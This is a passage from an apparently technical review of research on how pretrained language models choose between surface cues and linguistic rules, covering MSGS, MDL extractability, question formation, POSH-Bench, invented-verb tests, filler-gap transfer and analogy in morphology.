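|---|---|
| 1 million | Change not complete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly at 0% |

Without inoculation, only RoBERTa-base often used the linguistic feature, and even it used the surface feature much of the time. The other networks mostly followed the surface feature, although nearly all had passed the controls. The exceptions were the controls for the adjective and "eager to sleep" features, which networks pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a network learns to represent linguistic features from little text but needs far more to learn to use them instead of surface features.

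Networks do seem to represent linguistic features before they come to prefer them, but the evidence for when each happens is a little weak. The controls fine-tuned the whole network on thousands of labelled sentences, so they show that it could learn a feature quickly, a slightly weaker finding than that it already represented the feature. The claim that a linguistic preference emerges somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words depends on one network, RoBERTa-base, which had also been pretrained on other sources, such as news and web pages, and was larger than the networks trained on the smallest corpora.

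The results depended heavily on the cue. Most networks ignored sentence length even without inoculation, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features. RoBERTa-base was the only network that usually ignored the word "the" when it matched the labels perfectly. When title case competed with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 conflict items to adopt the linguistic feature, while the networks pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The conclusion "this model prefers surface cues" is therefore too general, and an evaluator has to run the experiment on the specific case of interest, such as liquids.

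### How easily a model can extract each feature

In the two-feature example, the classifier relied on the cue when the cue's values were larger than the rule's. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) looked for a counterpart to this size difference in a real network. They proposed that two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned model uses the rule: how easily the model can extract the rule compared with the cue, and how often the training data contain the cue without the rule.

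They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the labels for a set of sentences that the recipient already has. The sender divides the sentences into blocks. The labels of the opening block cost one bit each. A classifier trained on the blocks already sent then predicts the next block, and a label to which it gives the probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits:

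$$\text{MDL} = n_1 - \sum_{i \geq 1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels of block } i+1)$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of labels in the opening block, and *p*<sub>i</sub> comes from the classifier trained on the first *i* blocks. If a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.95 after a few examples, each later label takes only 0.07 bits to encode. If it is still guessing, each label takes a full bit. Easy features therefore have a low MDL. Accuracy at the end of training doesn't measure this, because a classifier may eventually reach 100% on both easy and hard features.

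The relative extractability of the rule is MDL(cue)/MDL(rule). A ratio above 1 means that the rule is easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues began with artificial sequences of ten numbers, in which the cue was always that the sequence contained a 2. When the rule was that the sequence contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and a small LSTM made no errors on cue-only sequences once these were 0.1% of its training data. When the rule was that the first number equaled the last, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making mistakes even when much of the training data contradicted the cue.

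The English experiments used acceptability judgements on three contrasts: subject-verb agreement, words like "ever" that need a negative context, and the gap after words like "what". They paired these contrasts with cues such as sentence length, tense, a singular noun or a particular word, in 20 combinations. In one combination, the acceptable sentences contain a negation, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The cue-only sentences, such as "\*The student who was not wrong ever resigned", have a negation in the wrong place.

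Each training set had 2,000 sentences, of which between 0% and 50% were cue-only. For each combination, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest share of cue-only sentences at which the model's F-score passed 0.99, and correlated that share with the MDL measures.

| Model | Correlation with the ratio | With the cue's MDL alone | With the rule's MDL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
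| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe with an LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative correlations in the ratio column support the hypothesis. The easier the rule was to extract compared with the cue, the fewer cue-only sentences the model needed. If the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models often learned the rule even when the cue matched the labels perfectly. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, though, the cue's MDL alone predicted the outcome nearly as well as the ratio did.

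The measure also overlaps with what it predicts. In the English tasks, Lovering and colleagues estimated MDL(rule) by training a classifier to separate cue-only sentences from sentences that had both the cue and the rule. A model that needs few examples to learn this distinction in the MDL test should also need few in fine-tuning. The researchers note that they found a correlation, and that showing a cause would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, for example by training the model on another task first.

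Their English test sets contain no sentences that follow the rule without the cue, because such sentences were often hard to generate. In a locative version, the test sentences would be "load the wagon with hay", "\*pour the glass with water" and "\*pour the glass with gravel". A model that accepted the with-frame only when the verb allows it and the noun is a solid would get an F-score of 1 and still reject "fill the glass with water". The results on artificial data suggest the risk is real, since the networks learned to handle sequences with both features for every rule but often failed on sequences with the rule alone.

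Studies of other training methods and kinds of data have found similar biases. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen on images in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The networks usually relied on the feature that a linear classifier could decode more easily before training. Some networks relied on a less reliable feature over a more reliable one that had a nonlinear relationship to the labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the work of Lovering and colleagues to reinforcement learning and reports that the fine-tuned models tended to rely on features that were easier to extract. It also cites a test of GPT-3 by Si and co-authors, in which the labelled examples were in the prompt and no parameters changed. GPT-3 tended to interpret the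 labels as sentiment when they could equally have referred to topic.

Extractability might also explain why the networks in MSGS ignored length. People can count words easily, but RoBERTa receives text in pieces that are often smaller than words, with no count included. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure MDL, so this is a guess.

### Question formation and the passive

In another version of the experiment, a model turns statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions. The English rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front, and the cue is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Both give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They give different questions when a relative clause follows the subject, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the cue gives "\*Doesn't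 my unicorn who sing does move?"

In earlier studies, networks trained on this task from scratch tended to move the first auxiliary, whereas some pretrained networks moved the correct one. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) investigated what in pretraining explains the difference. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a network that converts one text into another, on 100,000 matching items, then tested them on 10,000 conflict items. They did the same for the passive, where the rule is to move the object and the cue is to move the second noun. Following the cue produces an error in "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock", because the second noun is "ravens".

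The table gives the share of conflict items on which the network moved the correct auxiliary or noun. The networks in all rows have the same architecture, with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers.

| Pretraining text | Words | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 0.20 | 0.99 |
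| Web pages | 100 million | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Web pages and speech to children | 105 million | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Pretraining on five million words of speech to children improved performance on questions more than pretraining on 100 million words of Wikipedia. Networks pretrained on Wikipedia scored 0.46 with 10 million words, 0.27 with 100 million, and above 0.5 only with a billion. Adding the child-directed speech to either larger corpus didn't help. Mueller and Linzen suggest that simpler sentences make the structure easier to discover, and that a model might benefit from seeing them before harder text. They pretrained each network once and repeated only the fine-tuning, so the spread between pretraining runs is unknown, and the drop from 0.46 to 0.27 might be partly due to chance.

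Depth mattered more than width. Networks trained on speech to children scored 0.49, 0.58 and 0.73 with two, four and eight layers in each of the encoder and decoder, and sixteen layers gave no further gain. Among T5 models pretrained on web pages, a shallow, wide network did no better on questions than a deep, narrow one with fewer parameters, and did much worse on passives.

The same networks that moved the wrong auxiliary in most questions nearly always moved the right noun in passives. As in MSGS, one network can generalize by the structural rule for one contrast and by the surface cue for another.

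### Which training sentences favour the rule

*How to Plant Trees in LMs* compares whole corpora, which differ in vocabulary, topic and sentence length. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language with 72 words, so they could change one kind of sentence at a time. They ran each experiment with the same 50 seeds.

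In the question task, every declarative that the network had to turn into a question was a matching item. The network also had to copy other declaratives word for word. Some were centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end.

With right-branching copies only, or no copies, all 50 runs failed to learn the structural rule. With centre-embedded copies only, the runs strongly favoured it. Copying a sentence doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so the centre-embedded copies were not conflict items for the question task. They presumably forced the network to track which verb belongs to which subject, an ability it then used to form questions. So in the locative experiment, the rest of the training set can change the outcome even if it contains no locatives.

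A second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, gave similar results without any copying. The network could make the verb agree with the subject ("My zebra behind the peacocks smiles") or with the nearest noun. When 5% of the sentences were centre-embedded, most runs did worse than chance on new right-branching conflict items. When the share rose to 50%, most runs succeeded on conflict items of both shapes.

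Every run reached perfect accuracy on matching items. On conflict items, some runs swung up and down throughout training. Qin and colleagues measure this by total variation, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next, 2,000 steps later:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6, and one that stays at either level has 0. In the question task, the runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on conflict items. When the copied sentences mixed the two shapes, some seeds settled on the rule, some on the cue, and others kept switching. This may help explain the spread among the hundred copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS, although those copies started from a pretrained network and had far shorter training runs.

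The variety of the copied sentences mattered too. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct sentence structures among 50,000 centre-embedded copies. With fewer than five structures, the network applied the rule to the structures it had seen and failed on new ones. With between five and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the network reliably learned the rule. Results from a large training set generated from a handful of templates may therefore reflect the templates more than the model.

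These results also affect how to report a score. If accuracy on conflict items swings during training while accuracy on matching items stays at 100%, the result can depend on which checkpoint is chosen, and the usual validation score won't show the swings. Mueller and Linzen average over all checkpoints for this reason. Their 0.73 could then come from a network that is right on about three-quarters of the items throughout, or from one that alternates between succeeding and failing. Plotting every seed over time would distinguish these cases.

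### POSH-Bench and newer models

Later work has moved the experiment into pretraining. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) assembled up to 50 million words of the kind of language children encounter, about three-quarters of it speech. They then removed the sentences that distinguish the correct rule from its simpler rival, such as questions with a relative clause inside the subject. For question formation, these were about 0.2% of sentences. A network trained on the rest sees almost only matching items. In a comparison corpus, they put such sentences back at their natural rate, which amounts to inoculation without labels.

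Their benchmark, POSH-Bench, scores the networks on minimal pairs for four contrasts:

- **Questions:** "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" against "\*Did the man who the boy see will leave?"
- **Islands**, which are phrases that a question word can't be moved out of: "What did the girl see that he likes?" against "\*What did the girl see whether he likes?"
- **Binding**, the choice of noun for a word like "herself": "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "\*The boy said the girl likes himself".
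- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" against "\*Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table gives percentage accuracy after training on 50 million words, with the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, for comparison.

| Contrast | Transformer, sentences removed | Transformer, sentences put back | 5-gram, sentences removed | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 | 78.7 |
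| Islands | 72.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 | 95.1 |
| Binding | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 84.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 43.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn structural regularities from indirect evidence, because they score above chance on all four contrasts even after 10 million words. The transformer's lead over the 5-gram model supports this conclusion for binding and islands. On questions, however, the 5-gram model beat the transformer at every amount of text from 10 million to 100 million words, so the transformer's few points above 50% could easily come from local word sequences.

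Restoring the decisive sentences at a rate of 0.2% made no consistent difference. This is roughly in line with the MSGS results, where networks pretrained on 10 million to 100 million words needed a rate between 0.3% and 1%. The comparison is loose because the MSGS networks were trained on labeled conflict items, while these networks were only trained on more text.

POSH-Bench also complicates the case for training on speech to children. Yang and colleagues write that their child-oriented text beat Wikipedia on questions, but the accuracies they report show the opposite. At 50 million words, the transformer scored 53.8% with child-oriented text and 58.7% with Wikipedia, and Wikipedia was ahead at every other size too. Mueller and Linzen found a large advantage for child-directed speech on the same construction, but they had fine-tuned their networks to write questions, while Yang and colleagues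 compared the probabilities their models gave to complete questions.

Yang and colleagues also tried to build a preference for structure into the network, but no single change improved all the contrasts. Training a transformer to align its attention with the grammatical links between words gave the best scores on broad benchmarks such as BLiMP and improved question formation, but it didn't help with islands. Training on an artificial bracket language, combined with a temporary bias towards recent words, did help with islands.

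Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 to check the quality of their sentences. It scored above 90% on all nine subtypes, so current models can tell these sentences apart. But the high score doesn't show what GPT-5.4 would learn from a few thousand ambiguous labels. RoBERTa-base could also recognise the linguistic features in MSGS, yet it still relied on the surface ones in many runs. Finding out what GPT-5.4 would learn would require fine-tuning it on items that fit both the rule and the cue, then testing it on items where the two conflict, as in the older studies.

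### Applying the result to a finished model

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes ELECTRA-large on matching locatives and gets an LBS of −0.8. The network evidently tends to use the liquid cue when the labels fit both the cue and the rule. This doesn't show that the ELECTRA-large classifier in Veres and Sampson's study used that cue, because that classifier learned from CoLA, whose 8,551 training sentences may include conflict items such as an acceptable "spray" sentence with a liquid. The MSGS results suggest that a few dozen such items could change the outcome, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that sentences about other constructions could too. An LBS of 0.8 would be no more conclusive, since the CoLA classifier might have learned a different cue that the evaluator's training set didn't contain.

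An evaluator can learn more about the finished classifier from retraining if they have the same pretrained network and the original fine-tuning data. They could fine-tune several copies on unchanged CoLA and several more on CoLA with 26 or 86 locative conflict items added, about 0.3% and 1% of the total. If the original copies fail on new conflict items and adding 26 corrects most of the errors, CoLA's labels had not determined whether the network should use the rule or the cue, and it needed little evidence to switch. If adding 86 makes no difference, either the rule is hard for this network to extract or the rest of the data supports the cue too strongly. A control task that separates the two features would help distinguish these explanations.

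## Holding out verbs, frames and constructions

If adding a few dozen conflict items to the training data corrects a classifier's errors on locatives, the classifier may have learned which kinds of verb allow which frame, or only the right answers for the verbs in those items. To find out, an evaluator can keep some verbs or frames out of the training data and test the classifier on them.

### How far a test is from the training data

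The table lists five kinds of held-out test, starting with the closest to the training data. "Pilk" is an invented verb.

| Kept out of training | Locative example | What success rules out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Train on "pour water into the glass", test "pour sand into the bucket" | Memory for whole sentences | A list of verbs and their frames |
| Verbs | Train on "pour" and "spray", test "drip" and "splash" | A list of verbs learned from the labels | A noun cue, or what pretraining taught about "drip" |
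| Words | Test "pilk" after one or two example sentences | Any earlier record of the verb | The shape of the example sentences |
| Frames | Show "pilk" in the into-frame, test it in the with-frame | Copying the frame of the example | A habit of extending every verb to similar frames |
| Constructions | Train on plain statements, test questions and passives | Knowledge tied to one word order | Separate knowledge of each construction from pretraining |

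A random split of sentences usually puts "pour" in both the training and test sets, so to hold out a verb, the evaluator has to move all its sentences to the test set. Other verbs from the same class must stay in the training set. If "spray", "splash" and "squirt" were all held out, even a learner that sorted verbs into Pinker's classes would have no labels showing whether this class alternates, so its failure wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut.

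Choosing held-out verbs that are far from the training data doesn't remove a cue either. A classifier that follows the liquid cue will correctly reject "\*drip the floor with paint", even if it never saw "drip" in fine-tuning. The held-out verbs therefore need their own conflict items, such as "splash the wall with water", which is grammatical even though water is a liquid.

A model may also have met the held-out verbs thousands of times in pretraining. Invented words avoid this problem.

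### Teaching a model a new word

Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020), in *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, added invented verbs to BERT's vocabulary. They trained it on one sentence per verb, such as "The ___ will dax the ___ to the ___", with the nouns blanked out. Only the new word's weights were changed. They then compared the probability of "dax" in the frame that pairs with the training frame ("dax someone something") with its average probability in frames that don't pair with it.

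Across many English alternations, including spray/load, BERT favoured the paired frame 82% of the time, and it scored at or near 100% in about half of the tests. Nearly all its worst results came from alternations in which the verb loses its object. After training on "The boy will dax himself", BERT was right about 25% of the time on "The boy will dax". With the two sentences swapped, it was right about 75% of the time. Thrush and colleagues suggest that BERT treats a new verb as taking an object unless it has evidence otherwise.

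BERT had no earlier exposure to "dax", so it can't have relied on prior knowledge of the verb. But the into-frame and the with-frame both have an object followed by a prepositional phrase, and many of the comparison frames don't. BERT could do well on spray/load by predicting a new verb in any frame that resembles the one it has seen the verb in. Its failures on verbs that lose their object fit this explanation.

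The test also rewards a model only for extending verbs to new frames, whereas speakers extend some verbs and not others. A model that has seen "pilk" in the into-frame gets credit for accepting it in the with-frame, even though a verb that means something like "pour" shouldn't extend. With the nouns blanked out, the input didn't show BERT which kind of verb it was. The 82% therefore measures how readily BERT extends verbs. It doesn't address Baker's paradox, which is about how speakers avoid extending them too far.

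In another experiment, Thrush and colleagues taught BERT six invented verbs and six invented nouns, divided into two groups with three verbs and three nouns each. The 12 training sentences paired each verb with only two of the three nouns in its group. BERT then gave higher probability to the missing pairings within a group than to pairings across groups, so it can learn from a dozen sentences which verbs share a type of object. A model would use the same ability to learn the liquid cue.

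Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, tested the locative with invented nouns instead of verbs. "Thax" always named the thing moved and "gorx" the place. Each model learned the two nouns from 12 sentences in a single frame, either "I sprayed the thax onto the door" and "I sprayed the paint onto the gorx", or the with-frame equivalents. Some models learned from "load" instead of "spray". Again, only the representations of the new words could change.

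The test had 5,616 sentences with eight alternating verbs in 78 structures, including the other frame, passives, questions and clefts ("It was the man that sprayed the thax onto the gorx"). A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the right invented noun a higher probability than the wrong one. BERT scored 89.2%, DistilBERT 82.6% and RoBERTa 81.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The scores depended on where each noun had stood in training.

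| Model | "Thax" trained next to the verb | "Thax" trained after "with" | "Gorx" trained next to the verb | "Gorx" trained after "onto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.9 | 81.3 | 96.7 | 85.7 |
| DistilBERT | 90.1 | 61.8 | 96.6 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa | 79.8 | 74.2 | 89.2 | 80.6 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that BERT and DistilBERT favour nouns that stood next to the verb, while RoBERTa does better with places in general. RoBERTa also scored higher on each noun when that noun had been next to the verb, so the bias may extend to all three models. The gap for "thax" could come partly from "with", which can also introduce a tool ("loaded the hay with a pitchfork"). "Onto" is less ambiguous, but the scores for "gorx" still fell by 9 to 15 points.

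The models seem to have succeeded by treating the new nouns like familiar ones. The representation of "thax" moved close to those of mass nouns such as "paint", and "gorx" moved close to countable nouns. This happened even with "load", whose objects are typically countable. A model that represents "thax" as a substance can place it correctly in most of the test sentences, because it learned in pretraining where substances go in each of them. The experiment therefore shows that noun type is very useful to these models, but it can't show whether they relate the two frames to each other.

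The other frame was also not completely held out. Wilson and colleagues decided when to stop training using a validation set that included sentences in the other frame and in the passive. The models never trained on those sentences, but choosing the versions that did well on them probably raised the scores a little.

### Extending some verbs and holding back others

A fairer test of Baker's paradox would include both verbs that should extend to an unseen frame and verbs that shouldn't. Misra and Kim (2024) found both kinds among dative verbs in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*. Some verbs allow both the to-frame ("deliver the box to them") and the double-object frame ("deliver them the box"), while "say" allows only the to-frame ("say hello to me").

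Misra and Kim trained small networks on about 4.2 million words of speech to children. In that text, 26 verbs appeared in only one of the two frames. Linguists classify 12 of these verbs as alternating in English generally and the other 14 as non-alternating. The networks gave the unseen frame relatively more probability for the alternating verbs. Because the training text never showed these verbs in that frame, the networks must have used something else in the sentences to learn that "deliver" is more flexible than "say".

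That is better evidence of restraint than an 82% rate of extension, but Misra and Kim had chosen the network's settings partly because those settings gave good results on this comparison. The difference also might not come from the verbs' meanings, since "say" usually comes with words like "hello" and "goodbye", which seldom appear in the double-object frame with any verb.

Misra and Kim then taught the networks "pilked" from a single example, a sentence in one frame with a sentence of context before it. To measure how readily the networks extended the verb to the other frame, they took real sentences in that frame, replaced the verb with "pilked" and calculated the average log-probability per word piece. They varied whether each noun phrase was a pronoun, animate, definite, already mentioned or long across 36,288 examples.

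The networks extended "pilked" more readily when they had learned it from a typical sentence such as "Laura pilked her a box with blocks", where a short pronoun for a person comes first, than from an odd one such as "Mark pilked a cup with water her". The phrase right after the verb had about three times as much influence as the phrase that followed it. An evaluator who teaches a model each new verb with one sentence could therefore be measuring how typical that sentence is, and should use several sentences per verb.

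Misra and Kim don't treat this sensitivity as a flaw. Speakers choose between the two frames partly by the same properties, so the researchers predict that children might also learn more from a typical sentence. They have designed an experiment with children to test this.

They had first checked that their networks reproduced some known results. In a study by Conwell and Demuth, three-year-olds who heard a new verb in the double-object frame also used it in the to-frame, but those who heard it in the to-frame rarely used it in the double-object frame. The networks' scores showed the same asymmetry. However, the scores for the two directions came from different sentences, 95 in the to-frame and 160 in the double-object frame, and one set may be easier to predict regardless of the verb. A second replication is harder to use because the paper's text and figure caption give opposite directions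 for the effect.

### A new verb in a new word order

Familiar nouns had helped the models with "thax", so Wilson and colleagues tried to remove that help in a second experiment. They invented a verb, "blorked", and gave it six nouns as subjects and six as objects, choosing nouns that the models had not clearly preferred in either position. The models learned the verb from 288 active sentences like "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]".

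The table gives the percentage of nouns for which the model assigned a higher probability to the correct position than to the wrong one. The columns after the first include only nouns that the model had placed correctly in the training structure. "Object" means the noun that is the object in a plain active sentence.

| Model | Training structure | Other actives, subject first | Actives, object first | Passives, object first |
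|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.1 | 75.5 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| DistilBERT | 88.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| RoBERTa | 79.2 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 39.5 |

Five more copies of BERT, pretrained from different random starting weights, scored between 21.4% and 43.6% on the passives. Scores below 50% suggest a shortcut based on word order. A model that always predicts the subject nouns before the verb and the object nouns after it will be right about "The player has blorked the mushroom" and wrong about "The mushroom was blorked by the player".

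The results for passives may also have arisen because the models had seen "blorked" only in the active and grouped it with verbs that resist the passive, such as "cost" and "resemble". When Wilson and colleagues tested real verbs, the models' predictions for passives of "cost" looked much like those for "blorked". Questions such as "Which mushroom has the player blorked?" avoid this problem, since verbs without a passive still allow them. The models scored close to 50% on these questions, so they had failed to carry the nouns over to the new order but hadn't reversed them.

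It's unclear whether people would do better. Wilson and colleagues imagine a video game in which players can blork only mushrooms, clocks and starfish. A player who has heard "I just blorked the mushroom!" would surely accept "The mushroom was just blorked!" That seems right, but the player knows what blorking is, while the models had only an arbitrary list of nouns. People who had to learn the verb from the same 288 sentences might find it hard too, but the researchers didn't test this.

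### From one construction to another

In "I know what Mary bought today", "what" is the object of "bought", but the usual object position after the verb is empty. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty position a gap. English links fillers to gaps in several constructions, including clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today"), topicalisation ("These snacks, Mary bought today") and sentences with "tough" ("These snacks are tough to buy here"). In all of them, a gap can't occur inside a relative clause, so "\*These snacks, Mary bought the bag that carried today" is ungrammatical.

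If a model has one general rule for fillers and gaps, training on one construction should improve its performance on the others. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this on an LSTM trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. They retrained it on the same text plus 864 sentences built like clefts, half with a gap and half without ("It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today"). In a separate run, they added 864 topicalisation sentences instead.

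They measured surprisal right after the verb. If a network has learned the link, a filler should make a gap less surprising and an object more surprising. The scores in the table combine the two effects, and a negative score means the network has learned the link.

| Construction | Wikipedia only | Clefts added | Topicalisation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know what..." | −0.905 | −0.954 | −1.128 |
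| Clefts | −0.947 | −1.024 | −0.610 |
| "Tough" sentences | −1.887 | −1.878 | −1.871 |
| Topicalisation | 0.200 | 0.800 | −0.115 |

Adding clefts to the training data did not improve the network's score on topicalisation, and even adding topicalised sentences produced a score that wasn't significantly different from zero. Adding clefts also made the network worse at "tough" sentences. Before retraining, a filler had less effect on surprisal at a forbidden gap than at a permitted one, but afterwards the effect was equally large at both. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately, based on its surface form.

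The evidence from clefts is weaker than it appears. The network already handled simple clefts before retraining, so it had little to learn from the extra ones that could transfer. The added sentences also made up only about 0.03% of the roughly 3 million in the corpus, well below the share of labelled conflict items that MSGS networks with comparable pretraining needed. A better test of transfer would be to repeat the experiment with more topicalisation sentences, until the network has clearly learned the construction.

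Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, studied sentences with two gaps. In "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", "met" and "annoy" each lack an object, and "who" serves as the object of both. They call this across-the-board movement. Filling the second gap makes the sentence ungrammatical, as in "\*I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon". They also tested parasitic gaps, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where the gap after "talking to" is acceptable only because of the gap after "annoy".

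They used two scores. Let Δ be the surprisal of an object such as "you" minus the surprisal of a word such as "soon", which indicates a gap. The strict score counts how often the model prefers the gap after a filler. The lenient score counts how often a filler moves the preference towards the gap, even if the model still prefers the object:

$$\text{strict: } \Delta_{\text{filler}} > 0, \qquad \text{lenient: } \Delta_{\text{filler}} > \Delta_{\text{no filler}}$$

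Lan and colleagues trained a transformer on Wikipedia, then trained it again with 200 simple example sentences added. The percentages come from thousands of longer test sentences.

| Construction and score | Wikipedia only | Examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board, strict | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board, lenient | 56.7 | 97.2 |
| Parasitic gaps, strict | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps, lenient | 14.4 | 65.5 |

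Lan and colleagues take the improvement as tentative evidence that the network could learn these patterns and that ordinary text didn't contain enough examples. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences, so the network didn't just repeat what it had seen. They ran the experiment with one seed.

The retrained network could still have learned a cue. The added sentences and the test sentences all begin "I know who" or "I know that", and a network that predicts fewer objects anywhere after "I know who" would do well on the lenient score without linking the filler to either gap. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. On the strict score, the retrained network still preferred the ungrammatical sentence in nearly two-thirds of the across-the-board pairs and in about 95% of the parasitic ones. The strict score may be too harsh, because "you" is far more common than "soon",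 but together the two scores show only that the network's preferences changed, not that it learned a reliable grammar.

The score of 14.4% before retraining is well below the 50% that guessing would give. A network that had learned "one filler, one gap" would score this way. In "who John's talking to", the gap for "who" comes after "to", so the network would predict an object after the next verb. That generalisation is correct for most English sentences but fails on parasitic gaps, so these sentences serve as conflict items for it.

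Other experiments have found transfer. In work by Yao and colleagues, networks trained on text with essentially no datives still learned part of the preference for putting short phrases first. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025), Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg cite a study in which researchers removed every example of a rare construction from the text, and a network still learned something about it from related constructions. Transfer therefore seems to depend on how closely the constructions resemble each other, which a general rule wouldn't predict.

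### Rules and constructions

Most of these tests count it against a model if it does worse as the test items become less like the training items. Weissweiler and colleagues argue that this can be a mistake. A rule in their sense applies to every member of a category, however rare or unusual. They think natural languages consist instead of constructions, as construction grammar understands them, whose slots accept some fillers more readily than others.

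One of their examples is the double-object frame. "She told them something" is fine, while "She proclaimed them something" sounds odd, because simple verbs fit the frame better than ones that sound Latin. Another is "X is the new Y". People readily produce new examples, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense, although "orange" and "oil" both appear in other examples of the pattern. People find such sentences acceptable to varying degrees, depending on frequency, context and similarity to familiar examples. A model whose judgements vary in the same way would behave like a speaker, even if it failed a test that assumes a strict rule.

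COGS is a benchmark that asks models to translate sentences into logical formulas. Its designers expected a model that had learned from "Jane gave the cake to John" to handle "Jane gave John the cake", but models did badly. Weissweiler and colleagues argue that speakers choose between these frames based on context, dialect and the particular verb, so the failure may be consistent with how people use language.

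The reply doesn't quite apply to COGS, which tests whether a model can interpret a sentence, because speakers can understand a frame that they wouldn't choose. Someone who hears "She proclaimed them something" may find it odd, but knows who did the proclaiming. The argument is more convincing for acceptability, where speakers' own judgments are graded. Even there, it needs evidence for each case, because if researchers could excuse every failure as human-like flexibility, no held-out test could count against a model.

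### Evidence for analogy

Analogy is the main alternative to rules as an explanation of how models handle new words. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two explanations using English nouns formed from adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" ("availability"), and those in "-ish" usually take "-ness" ("selfishness"). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings and recorded whether GPT-J, a 2021 model with public training data, assigned a higher probability to the "-ity" noun or the "-ness" noun.

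They then fitted two simpler models to the nouns in GPT-J's training data. One learned rules, such as "adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*". The other compared each new adjective with all the stored ones. In simplified form, its probability for "-ness" with a new adjective *x* is

$$P(\text{-ness} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{-ness}} n_j\, e^{-d(x,j)}}{\sum_{j} n_j\, e^{-d(x,j)}}$$

Here *d*(*x*, *j*) is the distance between *x* and a stored adjective *j*, so close neighbours count most. The value of *n*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for every word in the type-based version of the model, and the number of times the derived noun occurs in the token-based version, so common words have more influence there. The researchers also fitted type-based and token-based versions of the rule model. The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each version predicted.

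| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The explanations make different predictions for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule model predicts "-ity", because "-tive" words usually take it. Analogy over types also predicts "-ity", because 88 words in "-lative" take "-ity" and 27 take "-ness". But analogy over tokens predicts "-ness", because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also produces "-ness".

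Rules and analogy make the same predictions for regular endings, so a perfect score on a regular pattern is no evidence that a model uses a rule. The same problem affects many grammar tests, including tests of subject-verb agreement. Hofmann and colleagues also report that GPT-J was sensitive to the frequency of individual words even for regular endings, which counts against the idea that it uses rules for regular words and analogy for the rest.

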